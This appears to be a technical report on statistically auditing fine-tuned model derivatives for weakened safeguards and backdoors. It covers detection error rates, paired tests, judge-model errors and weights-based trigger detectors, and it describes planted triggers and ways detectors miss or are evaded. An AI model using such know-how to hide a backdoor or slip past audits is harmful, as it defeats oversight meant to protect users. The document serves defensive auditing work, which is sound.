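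The same harm occurs in models that companies fine-tune on their own machines for customers. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a harmless dataset, it produced threats and sexual insults that they had not seen from the original. A test that counts only refusals would miss this change, because a model can refuse most harmful requests and still give worse answers to the rest.

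Han and Takahashi chose models from a list of about 2,700 tagged public derivatives of four small base models, which is closer to what an estimate of prevalence needs. They filtered the list by keyword and then favoured models with good documentation. Of the seven Llama fine-tunes in their main test, six scored below the official chat model on safety and one scored above it. The Qwen fine-tunes showed no average fall in safety. They state that their sample was not uniformly random, and publishers who document their models well may also take more care over safety.

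### Malicious code and backdoors

The evidence on malicious code is better, because some researchers have scanned large numbers of models without first searching for suspicious words. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a test of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from repositories last updated in 2025. The test flagged 23 as suspicious, or about 3 in 10,000, though some of those flags may be false. It also left out about 12 per cent of the models because they needed extra software to run. The Malspark scan found a lower rate in a different format, with five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories.

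No credible estimate exists of how common backdoors in model weights are. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 public models that nobody had tampered with for the experiment. One flagged two of them, while the other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102. Such a small audit is weak evidence about prevalence, especially since the flags were probably false alarms.

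Even a large random sample with no flags would not establish how rare harmful derivatives are. The expected share of models correctly flagged is prevalence multiplied by sensitivity, so if a detector has almost no sensitivity to backdoors with unknown triggers, it will find almost none of them, however common they are.

### From prevalence to precision

The earlier formula for precision, πS / (πS + (1 − π)F), where π is prevalence, S is sensitivity and F is the false positive rate, follows from Bayes' rule:

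P(harmful, given a flag) = P(flag, given harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag).

The top of the fraction is S times π. The bottom covers every flagged model, so it adds the harmless ones, (1 − π)F.

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models, of which 20 are harmful, using a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate. The detector flags 18 of the 20 harmful models and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the roughly 118 flags are correct, a precision of about 15 per cent, even though the detector correctly clears 99 per cent of the harmless models.

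The table repeats the calculation with prevalence ten times higher and ten times lower. In the last column, the auditor runs a second test on the flagged models only. This test has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors.

| Harmful models in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision | Precision after second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% | 99% |
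| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% | 62% |

The number of false flags hardly changes between rows, because nearly all the models in each row are harmless. With 20 harmful models, the second test keeps about 16 of the 18 true flags and only one of the 100 false ones. But using both tests lowers sensitivity from 90 to 81 per cent, so the auditor misses about four harmful models instead of two.

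When a harm is rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision much more than raising sensitivity does. If the first test caught all 20 harmful models, its precision would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. If instead its sensitivity stayed at 90 per cent and its false positive rate fell to 0.1 per cent, its precision would rise to 64 per cent.

Common harms do not have this problem. If fine-tuning had weakened the safeguards of 20 per cent of the models, the original detector's precision would be 96 per cent. An auditor should therefore calculate precision separately for each harm. A flag for weakened safeguards may justify warning the publisher straight away, but a flag for a backdoor would usually need more evidence, even if the detector were equally accurate.

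The share of models flagged is also a poor estimate of prevalence. With 20 harmful models, the detector flags 1.18 per cent of the population, nearly six times the true prevalence of 0.2 per cent. If q is the share flagged in a random sample, the auditor can correct for errors with

π = (q − F) / (S − F).

Here that gives (0.0118 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.2 per cent. When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in F. If the auditor wrongly believed that F was 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimated prevalence would be slightly below zero.

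### Why two tests may be little better than one

The second test in the table works well because it flags only 1 per cent of the harmless models that the first test flagged. It might flag many more if both tests react to the same harmless feature, such as traces of an unusual merging method. If it flagged 30 of the 100 harmless models, the auditor would have about 16 true flags and 30 false ones, a precision of 35 per cent instead of 94.

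Bulut gives an example of such repeated errors. A language model reviewed summaries of the weight changes in 320 harmless fine-tunes and wrongly flagged seven. When it reviewed the same summaries with a different description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, it flagged six, five of which it had also flagged the first time. If the errors had been independent, there would have been only about a 12 per cent chance of even one fine-tune being flagged both times.

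Different tests can also miss the same harmful models. Hurtado combined measurements of a model's internal activity and its weights, but both compare the derivative with a trusted base model. When Hurtado used an already altered model as the base, neither measurement detected the missing safeguards. Similarly, two sets of English questions could both miss a weakness that appears only in Portuguese.

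Many behaviour tests use the same judge, the model that decides whether an answer complies with a harmful request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that estimates of harmful compliance depend strongly on the judge when answers are borderline. Sokhansanj compared five judges with human verdicts on 300 answers. The best judge agreed with the human about compliance 99.7 per cent of the time, and the worst 68.3 per cent. If the judge is bad, a second set of questions scored by the same judge would do little to correct its errors.

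*Example: An auditor asks a derivative for help with fraud and later for help with burglary. Both times it replies with a long story that contains no usable advice. The same judge mistakes both stories for compliance, and the auditor wrongly treats the second flag as confirmation of the first.*

To avoid this mistake, an auditor should measure the second test's false positive rate on harmless models that the first test has already flagged. Such models are hard to collect, because a first test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag only about 30 models in a clean reference set of 3,000.

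### How many clean models does a low error rate require?

To measure a false positive rate, an auditor runs the detector on clean models and counts the flags. A small clean set cannot establish a low rate, even if the detector flags nothing. If the true rate is F, the chance that n independently chosen clean models all pass is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below F, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

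(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

For F = 0.1 per cent, n is 2,995, or about 3,000 clean models. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n when no error occurs in n trials.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate | False flags this would allow in 10,000 harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
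| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single false alarm raises the number of harmless models needed for the 0.1 per cent limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The last row also shows how hard it is to prove that two tests are independent. Two independent tests with 1 per cent false positive rates would both flag only 0.01 per cent of harmless models, but confirming that rate directly would take about 30,000 harmless models.

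Published clean sets are much smaller. Bulut used 320 harmless models and decided in advance to accept up to nine false alarms, which would keep the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Seven occurred, giving an observed rate of 2.2 per cent and an upper limit of 4.07 per cent. In the population with 20 harmful models in 10,000, those rates would produce about 218 and 406 false flags respectively. At 90 per cent sensitivity, precision would be 8 or 4 per cent. Hurtado had 37 harmless models, so even with no false alarms the upper limit would have been about 8 per cent.

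The calculation assumes that the clean models are independent and resemble the population under test. Three thousand compressed copies of one model provide little more evidence than a single copy. Similar training runs also provide overlapping evidence. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA experiments, all three runs fell on the same side of the 10-point line for 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Bulut's 320 fine-tunes had separate seeds and data, but all came from one small base model and one training method, so the limit may not hold for other families.

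An auditor can apply the same rule to prevalence. If a perfect detector found nothing harmful in a random sample of 3,000 models, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that prevalence was below 0.1 per cent. A hub of 3.2 million models could still contain up to about 3,200 harmful ones. With 90 per cent sensitivity, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,300 to establish the same limit, even if every flag proved false on closer examination.

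## How can a model's answers be turned into a valid statistical test?

An auditor can send the same harmful prompts to a derivative and its base, count the harmful answers from each, and calculate how unlikely a difference that large would be if the derivative were acceptable. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide how much change is acceptable, avoid counting the same evidence twice, and allow for mistakes by the judge model that labels the answers.

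### Choosing the null hypothesis

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the auditor rejects only if the data make it implausible. "This derivative behaves exactly like its base" is a poor null hypothesis. People fine-tune models to change their behaviour, so the claim is false for nearly every fine-tune, and a large enough test will reject it.

Suppose fine-tuning turns harmless answers into harmful ones on 3 per cent of prompts and does the reverse on 2 per cent, a net rise of one percentage point. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the measured rise (the typical size of its chance error) is 1.6 points, so the auditor will usually miss the rise. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the auditor will almost always flag the model, even though it is no more dangerous than in the first case.

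In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on five groups of ordinary tasks. Their test compared the toxicity of each fine-tune's answers with that of the original model's answers, and could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. At first they allowed only as much change in toxicity as they got by adjusting the original model's sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. All five fine-tunes failed the test in all 24 repetitions, but they began to pass as the researchers allowed more change.

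A more useful null hypothesis includes a tolerance, δ. If d is the derivative's harmful-answer rate minus the base's, the two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: d ≤ δ
- alternative: d > δ

δ expresses how much extra harm is acceptable, so it can't be calculated. The choice belongs to whoever will act on the result and answer for it, such as the hub that might remove the model or the company that might deploy it. They should fix δ before anyone sees the results. They may want different values for different harms, since five points might be tolerable for rude language but far too many for weapons instructions.

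Richter and colleagues tried several reference points for the tolerance, including the change caused by sampling settings, the change in translation quality caused by adding worked examples to the prompt, and the distance between the original and an "uncensored" Llama model. The last value is too generous for an audit of safeguards, because the uncensored model would pass.

If the tolerance is set relative to the base and the base already gives many harmful answers, a derivative can pass while being just as bad, so the auditor may want an absolute limit too. Small changes can also add up if each model is compared only with the previous version. Three rounds of fine-tuning that each add 4 points would all pass a 5-point test, but the last model would be 12 points worse than the first. Comparing every derivative with the original base avoids this.

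Passing such a test does not certify a model as safe, since a test with few prompts will pass almost any model. To certify a model, an auditor has to reverse the hypotheses, as *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does. The null hypothesis is then that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and the auditor rejects it only if the model gives enough good answers.

### A paired test with 200 prompts

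Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 harmful prompts to the base and the derivative and collects one answer to each prompt from each model. The base gives 12 harmful answers (6 per cent) and the derivative gives 40 (20 per cent).

| | Derivative harmful | Derivative harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harmful | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Base harmless | 32 | 156 | 188 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two models' answers got the same label on 164 prompts. Of the other 36 answers, 32 became harmful and 4 became harmless after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had no net effect, each of the 36 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 32 or more heads in 36 tosses is about one in a million, which is the p-value for "no net increase". This is called an exact McNemar test.

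The p-value does not show how large the change is. The effect size here is d = (32 − 4) / 200, or 14 points. Its standard error is

√{[(32 + 4)/200 − 0.14²] / 200} = 0.028, or 2.8 points,

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20 points.

To include the tolerance, the auditor subtracts it from the effect before dividing by the standard error. With δ at 5 points, the result is (14 − 5) / 2.8, or about 3.2 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.0007. With δ at 10 points, it is only 1.4 standard errors and the p-value is 0.08. An auditor with a cut-off of 0.05 would flag the model under the first tolerance and pass it under the second. (An auditor testing thousands of models would need a much stricter cut-off.)

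Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more precise, because some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any model. With two separate sets of 200 prompts, the standard error would have been 3.3 points, and the auditor would have needed about 270 prompts per model to match the precision of the paired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain "free" because it requires no extra answers.

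The result applies only to prompts like those 200. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and neither is this one.

### Repeated answers are not extra prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the verdict from one answer matched the verdict from several answers 92.5 per cent of the time. Agreement was 98.7 per cent when the model always picked the most likely next word and 90.3 per cent at the most random setting tested. The study recommends at least three answers per prompt.

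More answers help, but they do not replace more prompts.

*Example: An auditor asks both models how to pick a lock, 1,000 times each. The derivative always explains and the base always refuses. The auditor has overwhelming evidence about lock-picking and almost none about fraud, drugs or weapons.*

There are two sources of chance error. One is the randomness of the answers, and the other is the choice of prompts, since a different set of 200 might have been easier or harder to refuse. If each model answers each of n prompts K times, the variance of the measured difference (the square of its standard error) is

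(variance between prompts + variance between answers / K) / n.

Raising K shrinks only the second term. In the example with 200 prompts, the total variance per prompt was about 0.16. Suppose 0.06 of it came from differences between prompts and 0.10 from random answers. Five answers per prompt would then cut the standard error from 2.8 to 2.0 points, and even unlimited answers would leave it at 1.7. An auditor who treated the 1,000 pairs of answers as independent would calculate 1.3 points, which is too low because the pairs come from only 200 prompts rather than 1,000 different ones.

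To avoid this mistake, the auditor averages the answers to each prompt and treats each prompt as one observation. Repeating prompts can still be worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests of knowledge and skill, and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Wang also notes an exception to the rule of treating each prompt as one observation. If the auditor cares only about one fixed list, such as 200 requests that a regulator says every model must refuse, the choice of prompts adds no error.

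Setting the model to pick the most likely word every time would also remove most of the randomness. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour the auditor is trying to measure. The auditor should test the fine-tuned model at the settings its users will use.

Reworded or translated prompts raise the same problem as repeated answers. Miller measured the effect on a mathematics test of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping each problem with its translations gave 1.62. The 2,500 questions gave only about as much information as 700 independent ones. An auditor who tests safeguards in several languages should group each prompt with its translations.

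### Ranking a derivative among harmless relatives

The paired test needs a score with a clear meaning, such as the share of harmful answers. Many detectors produce a number with no natural limit, such as the size of an unusual pattern in the weights. An auditor can still judge whether that number is high by comparing it with the scores of a clean reference set. If the set contains n models, the conformal p-value is

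p = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1).

Suppose that 5 of 199 reference models score at least as high as the suspect. The p-value is then (5 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.03, where the added 1s count the suspect itself. If the suspect is harmless and resembles the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks, so its chance of ranking in the top six is 3 per cent. This reasoning works for any detector and any distribution of scores. With n reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 199 models cannot give a value below 0.005.

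The method assumes that a harmless suspect is exchangeable with the reference models, meaning that only chance determines its rank among them. This assumption fails if the suspect differs from the reference models for a reason unrelated to harm.

*Example: All the reference models are small LoRA adapters. The suspect is a harmless full fine-tune, which changes far more weights. It gets the highest score and a p-value of 0.005, but the auditor has only detected the training method.*

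The reference set should therefore match the suspect in base model, training method and purpose, which can be hard. *CBD* (2023) looks for backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, by comparing them with a few harmless models that the defender trains. The defender has little data, so these models behave differently from the well-trained ones under inspection, and some get very high scores. Those scores can push the threshold too high, which would let backdoored models through. To compensate, *CBD* adjusts the p-value by assuming that a certain number of the reference scores are outliers.

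Another remedy is to give more weight to the reference models that most resemble the suspect. *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that the smallest possible p-value then depends on the suspect. For example, if the suspect is a full fine-tune and the auditor uses only the 20 full fine-tunes among the 199 reference models, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.005 to 1/21, or about 0.05.

Even with a well-matched reference set, the p-values are valid only on average over all the sets the auditor might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an auditor with an unlucky set may have too high an error rate across all later tests. With 199 reference models and a cut-off of 0.05, the average false positive rate is 5 per cent, but one set in twenty would give a rate above about 7.8 per cent. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted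 p-values that hold for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 95 per cent, but make the test somewhat less sensitive.

An undetected harmful model in the reference set usually makes the test miss harmful models rather than raise false alarms. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), such contamination tends to make p-values too large if harmful models score higher than harmless ones. For example, if three of the 199 reference models were harmful and had the top three scores, any suspect that scored below them would get a p-value of at least 4/200, or 0.02.

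A more basic limitation is that a conformal p-value measures how unusual a model is, so it can miss a common harm. For example, most of the instruction-tuned adapters in the experiments by Cao and colleagues had weakened safeguards. If an auditor built a reference set from such adapters without checking their answers, another adapter with weakened safeguards would look normal. The paired test with a tolerance is a better choice for detecting weakened safeguards. Ranking suits rarer harms and detectors whose scores can't be interpreted on their own.

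### When the judge misreads the answers

Both tests assume the labels are correct, but fine-tuning can change a model's writing style as well as which requests it complies with, and a judge may confuse the two. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on five harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 safety prompts. One of them, a Qwen model with four billion weights, learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety judge, labelled 27.0 per cent of the model's answers to the safety prompts as harmful before this fine-tuning and 48.7 per cent afterwards.

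Many of those answers were single letters, which could not help anyone do harm, so the judge had counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Training the same model on true-or-false questions moved its score the other way, to 5.2 per cent, but that may not be a real improvement in safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly and so can reveal gibberish. An auditor could label incoherent answers separately and report their number. These answers should not count as safe by default, because the model may still give harmful answers in the format it was trained on. The auditor could test for this by rewriting the harmful prompts as multiple-choice questions.

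A judge can also make mistakes on fluent answers. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested a guard model, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Averaged over three training runs, the share of Korean answers to harmful prompts flagged by the guard rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent. The share in English did not detectably change.

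In one of those runs, the guard's label changed on 53 of 291 Korean prompts, 47 for the worse and 6 for the better. That is a net rise of 14.1 percentage points, and a paired test gives a p-value of about three in a billion. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a sample of the answers without knowing which model had written them, and found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers also read some of the answers and found smaller rises that could have been due to chance.

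The fine-tuning had probably done real damage, but the guard's labels overstated it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the guard's labels would justify a flag. The first outside reader's labels would not, because their 95 per cent interval, 2.9 to 8.9 points, extends below 5. More prompts would not have corrected the overstatement, only made the estimate from the guard's labels more precise.

The same guard's flag rate on the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts also rose by 5.5 points. If that increase came entirely from false positives, and false positives rose by the same amount on the harmful prompts, the average rise of 12.7 points would shrink to 7.2. The adjustment is rough because nobody read those answers, but an auditor can run this check on every derivative without hiring readers.

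### Correcting the rate for known errors

If people label a sample of answers, the auditor can measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. Let S now be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and F the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then

true harmful rate = (observed rate − F) / (S − F).

This is the same correction used to estimate prevalence from the share of flagged models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests.

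In the example with 200 prompts, suppose the judge has S = 90 per cent and F = 5 per cent. The base's observed rate of 6 per cent becomes (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1.2 per cent. The derivative's 20 per cent becomes 17.6 per cent. The corrected rise is 16.5 points, larger than the observed 14, because the judge missed some harmful answers. But if the judge makes more false alarms on the derivative's style of writing, the corrected rise can be smaller than the observed one.

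| False positive rate on the derivative's answers | Derivative's corrected rate | Rise over the base |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.6% | 16.5 points |
| 10% | 12.5% | 11.3 points |
| 15% | 6.7% | 5.5 points |

The auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors on each model's own answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge barely distinguished right from wrong in the more accurate model's answers, with an S − F of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other model. The correction divides by S − F, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

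Fiedler got better results with a method that starts from human labels for each model:

estimate = rate in the human-labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers).

When the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on human judgments. In the biology test, this method got the direction right but still estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

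Human labels for thousands of derivatives would cost too much. A workable compromise is to estimate the judge's error rates for groups of similar models and reserve human readers for derivatives near or above the limit. The readers need a random sample of answers, including ones the judge passed, or they cannot find what it misses. Error rates also vary by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

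The judge's error rates are estimates, and Feng and colleagues show how to allow for their uncertainty. Suppose the limit is a true harmful rate of 10 per cent, and the judge again has S = 90 per cent and F = 5 per cent. A model exactly at the limit would have an observed rate of 5 + 0.85 × 10, or 13.5 per cent. If the judge labels 2,000 answers and its error rates come from 50 harmful and 150 harmless answers labelled by people, their formula gives a margin of 3.0 points for a 5 per cent risk of error. The auditor can certify a model with an observed rate below 10.5 per cent and, by the same reasoning, flag one above 16.5 per cent, but models in between remain undecided.

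Having the judge label ten times as many answers would reduce the margin only to 2.8 points. Most of the uncertainty is about F, so ten times as many human labels would halve the margin. Feng and colleagues also found that a test using a poor judge can be weaker than one using the human labels alone.

### Why the refusal rate is not enough

Refusals are much easier to recognise than harmful advice, so the refusal rate is a tempting score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the audit of 21 open-weight models, used two judges from different model families. The correlation between their estimates was 0.99 for how often each model refused harmless prompts, but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On one test, a Llama model's harmful compliance was 0.11 per cent according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to the other.

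Refusing often does not make a model safe. Across the 21 models, those that refused more harmless prompts were about as likely as the rest to comply with harmful ones (correlation −0.03).

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than Qwen but also gave far more harmful answers, so an auditor who ranked these models by how readily they refuse would rank Airavata above Qwen.

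That correlation was measured across the 21 models and doesn't show how a base model changes when it is fine-tuned, so a fall in refusals after fine-tuning might still be a useful warning. The evidence for this is mixed. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiment, refusals of harmful prompts fell by 5.3 points in English and 9.3 in Swahili, but the guard detected no increase in unsafe answers in either language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance and harmfulness moved together more closely in larger models. In their smallest model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell.

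A model can answer a request without doing harm, for instance by explaining why a plan is dangerous or by producing nonsense. The auditor should therefore sort answers into refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and incoherent answers, and apply the tolerance to the share that are harmful. A sudden fall in refusals is still a good reason to have a person read some of the answers.

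## Which detectors can find behaviour that ordinary prompts do not reveal?

Several detectors can find a backdoor in a laboratory model without knowing its trigger, and a few made no mistakes in their published tests. These results are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on a public hub, because many of the tests used few clean models and researchers planted nearly all the backdoors.

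Some detectors only do arithmetic on the weights, so they need little compute and never run a model that may be dangerous. Others run the model and examine its answers or internal activity. These need more compute, but they can confirm that a suspected trigger changes what the model does.

### Patterns in the weight changes

An auditor who has both the suspect and its base model can calculate exactly what fine-tuning changed:

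ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base).

A LoRA adapter needs no subtraction, because multiplying its two thin matrices gives the weight change, ΔW. A backdoor is often a simple rule, such as "if this word appears, give that answer", and training on it repeatedly pushes the weights in much the same direction. An ordinary task usually needs more varied changes.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for that difference with singular values. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value gives the strength of one pattern. The method calculates five statistics for a weight change:

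- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy, −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of pattern j (low when a few patterns dominate)
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few individual weights changed far more than the rest.

Suppose a harmless adapter has four patterns, each with strength 2. The largest share of the total is 25 per cent, and the entropy is 1.39. A backdoored adapter with strengths 5, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total, but its largest share is 62.5 per cent and its entropy is 1.07.

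The researchers took these statistics from four weight tables in a single layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit a formula that turns these numbers into a suspicion score. They repeated this for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with two or three billion weights. For each model, the formula correctly classified all 100 new adapters, of which 50 were clean and 50 were poisoned.

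No errors on 50 clean adapters is compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 6 per cent. The sensitivity figure is weaker evidence, because the poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the ones used to fit the formula: a rare token, "cf", and the phrase "Important update:". The experiment therefore shows that the formula can detect new examples of a familiar backdoor. An auditor of a public hub would not have 100 labelled examples of the backdoors that real attackers use.

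### Ranking every token in the vocabulary

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no poisoned examples and tries to name part of the trigger. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored versions agreed with the wrong answer if the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

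The method works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads as single units:

1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, using the tables that read incoming tokens in the early layers.
2. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record x(k), the average set of numbers that reaches each layer for token k.
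3. Calculate the size of ΔW x(k), called the salience σ(k). It measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.
4. Standardise the salience against clean fine-tunes of the same base: z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for the same token across pairs of clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest z from the ten places examined.
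6. Discard punctuation and very short fragments, and report the token with the highest remaining score.

The auditor never runs the suspect model. The second step takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse its results for every suspect with the same base model.

Standardising matters because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to affect the same tokens. The raw saliences of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. For example, if "mode" has a salience of 8 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 3, against a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8, so it ranks far above "mode" despite its lower raw salience. In a test on three triggers, the method found all three with standardising and none without it.

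Khilar wrote down the full procedure before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the real trigger. The 14 models came from two small model families and used only six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated backdoors would.

An auditor can also use a model's highest z as a suspicion score, but a change in the training recipe caused false alarms in one experiment. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models trained in the usual way. Two of six clean models then exceeded it, by 5 and 6 per cent, because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and so were not exchangeable with the reference models. Rescaling every weight change to the typical size for a clean model removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that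 experiment. However, zero false alarms among six clean models is still compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39 per cent.

A high score also does not prove that a backdoor works. One model's backdoor had stopped working after further training, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. In another test, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values. The method detects a trace left by training on the trigger, which may be separate from the weights that cause the behaviour. An attacker who knows the formula can also train the model to hide that trace.

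### Has the model learned a trigger or only a phrase?

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) added a control that most earlier work comparing models had left out. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

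One method ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them. It ranked the real trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked the same phrase just as high in the harmless control. A high rank therefore indicates that the model has learned to respond to a phrase, but not whether the phrase causes harm.

*Example: A bank fine-tunes a model on letters that all begin with "Harbour Account Services". The phrase gets a very high score. It changes nothing except the letterhead.*

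Khilar tried to rule out this explanation by training harmless decoy phrases alongside the triggers. But the decoys "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" shared words with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", so "ledger" occurred in more training prompts than any word found only in a decoy. Its high rank may partly reflect how often the model saw it. An auditor should therefore treat the top token as a lead and run the model with and without the phrase before calling it a trigger.

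Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for words that describe the hidden behaviour. Their best method takes the main directions of the weight change and estimates which output words each direction would make more likely. In 11 of 12 experiments, its first ten words included one naming the behaviour. The researchers chose the correct words in advance to score the lists, so this result is not a sensitivity of 92 per cent. An auditor would have to spot the suspicious word without knowing the correct words, and harmless models produce lists of words too.

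Larger models may be harder to screen from their weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency to develop backdoor detectors. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with good reference sets, but it became much less effective on large, complex models. The programme had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, although this needs far more computing.

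Khilar cites one weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. There are no results for Khilar's own method on models with more than half a billion weights.

### Triggers in image adapters

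The best evidence on false alarms comes from image generation, where researchers have tested a detector on hundreds of real public adapters. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also scores every token in the vocabulary. It puts each token into four short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter responds, without generating any images.

For adapters that change the image-building part of the model, the suspicion score compares the strongest tokens with a slightly larger group:

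score = (sum of the top 5 responses) / (sum of the top 20 responses).

If all 20 responses are equal, the score is 0.25. If the top five are each ten times as strong as the other 15, the score is 50/65, or 0.77. For adapters that change the part of the model that processes the prompt, the method uses the largest single response instead. In both cases, the method flags an adapter that scores at or above the 90th percentile of similar clean adapters.

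Liu and Zhang made 840 backdoored adapters with four published attacks and tested them alongside 840 popular adapters from public websites. The method flagged 811 of the backdoored adapters (96.5 per cent) and 92 of the public ones (11 per cent). The researchers counted the public adapters as harmless, so they treated those 92 as false positives. A threshold at the 90th percentile should produce a false positive rate near 10 per cent.

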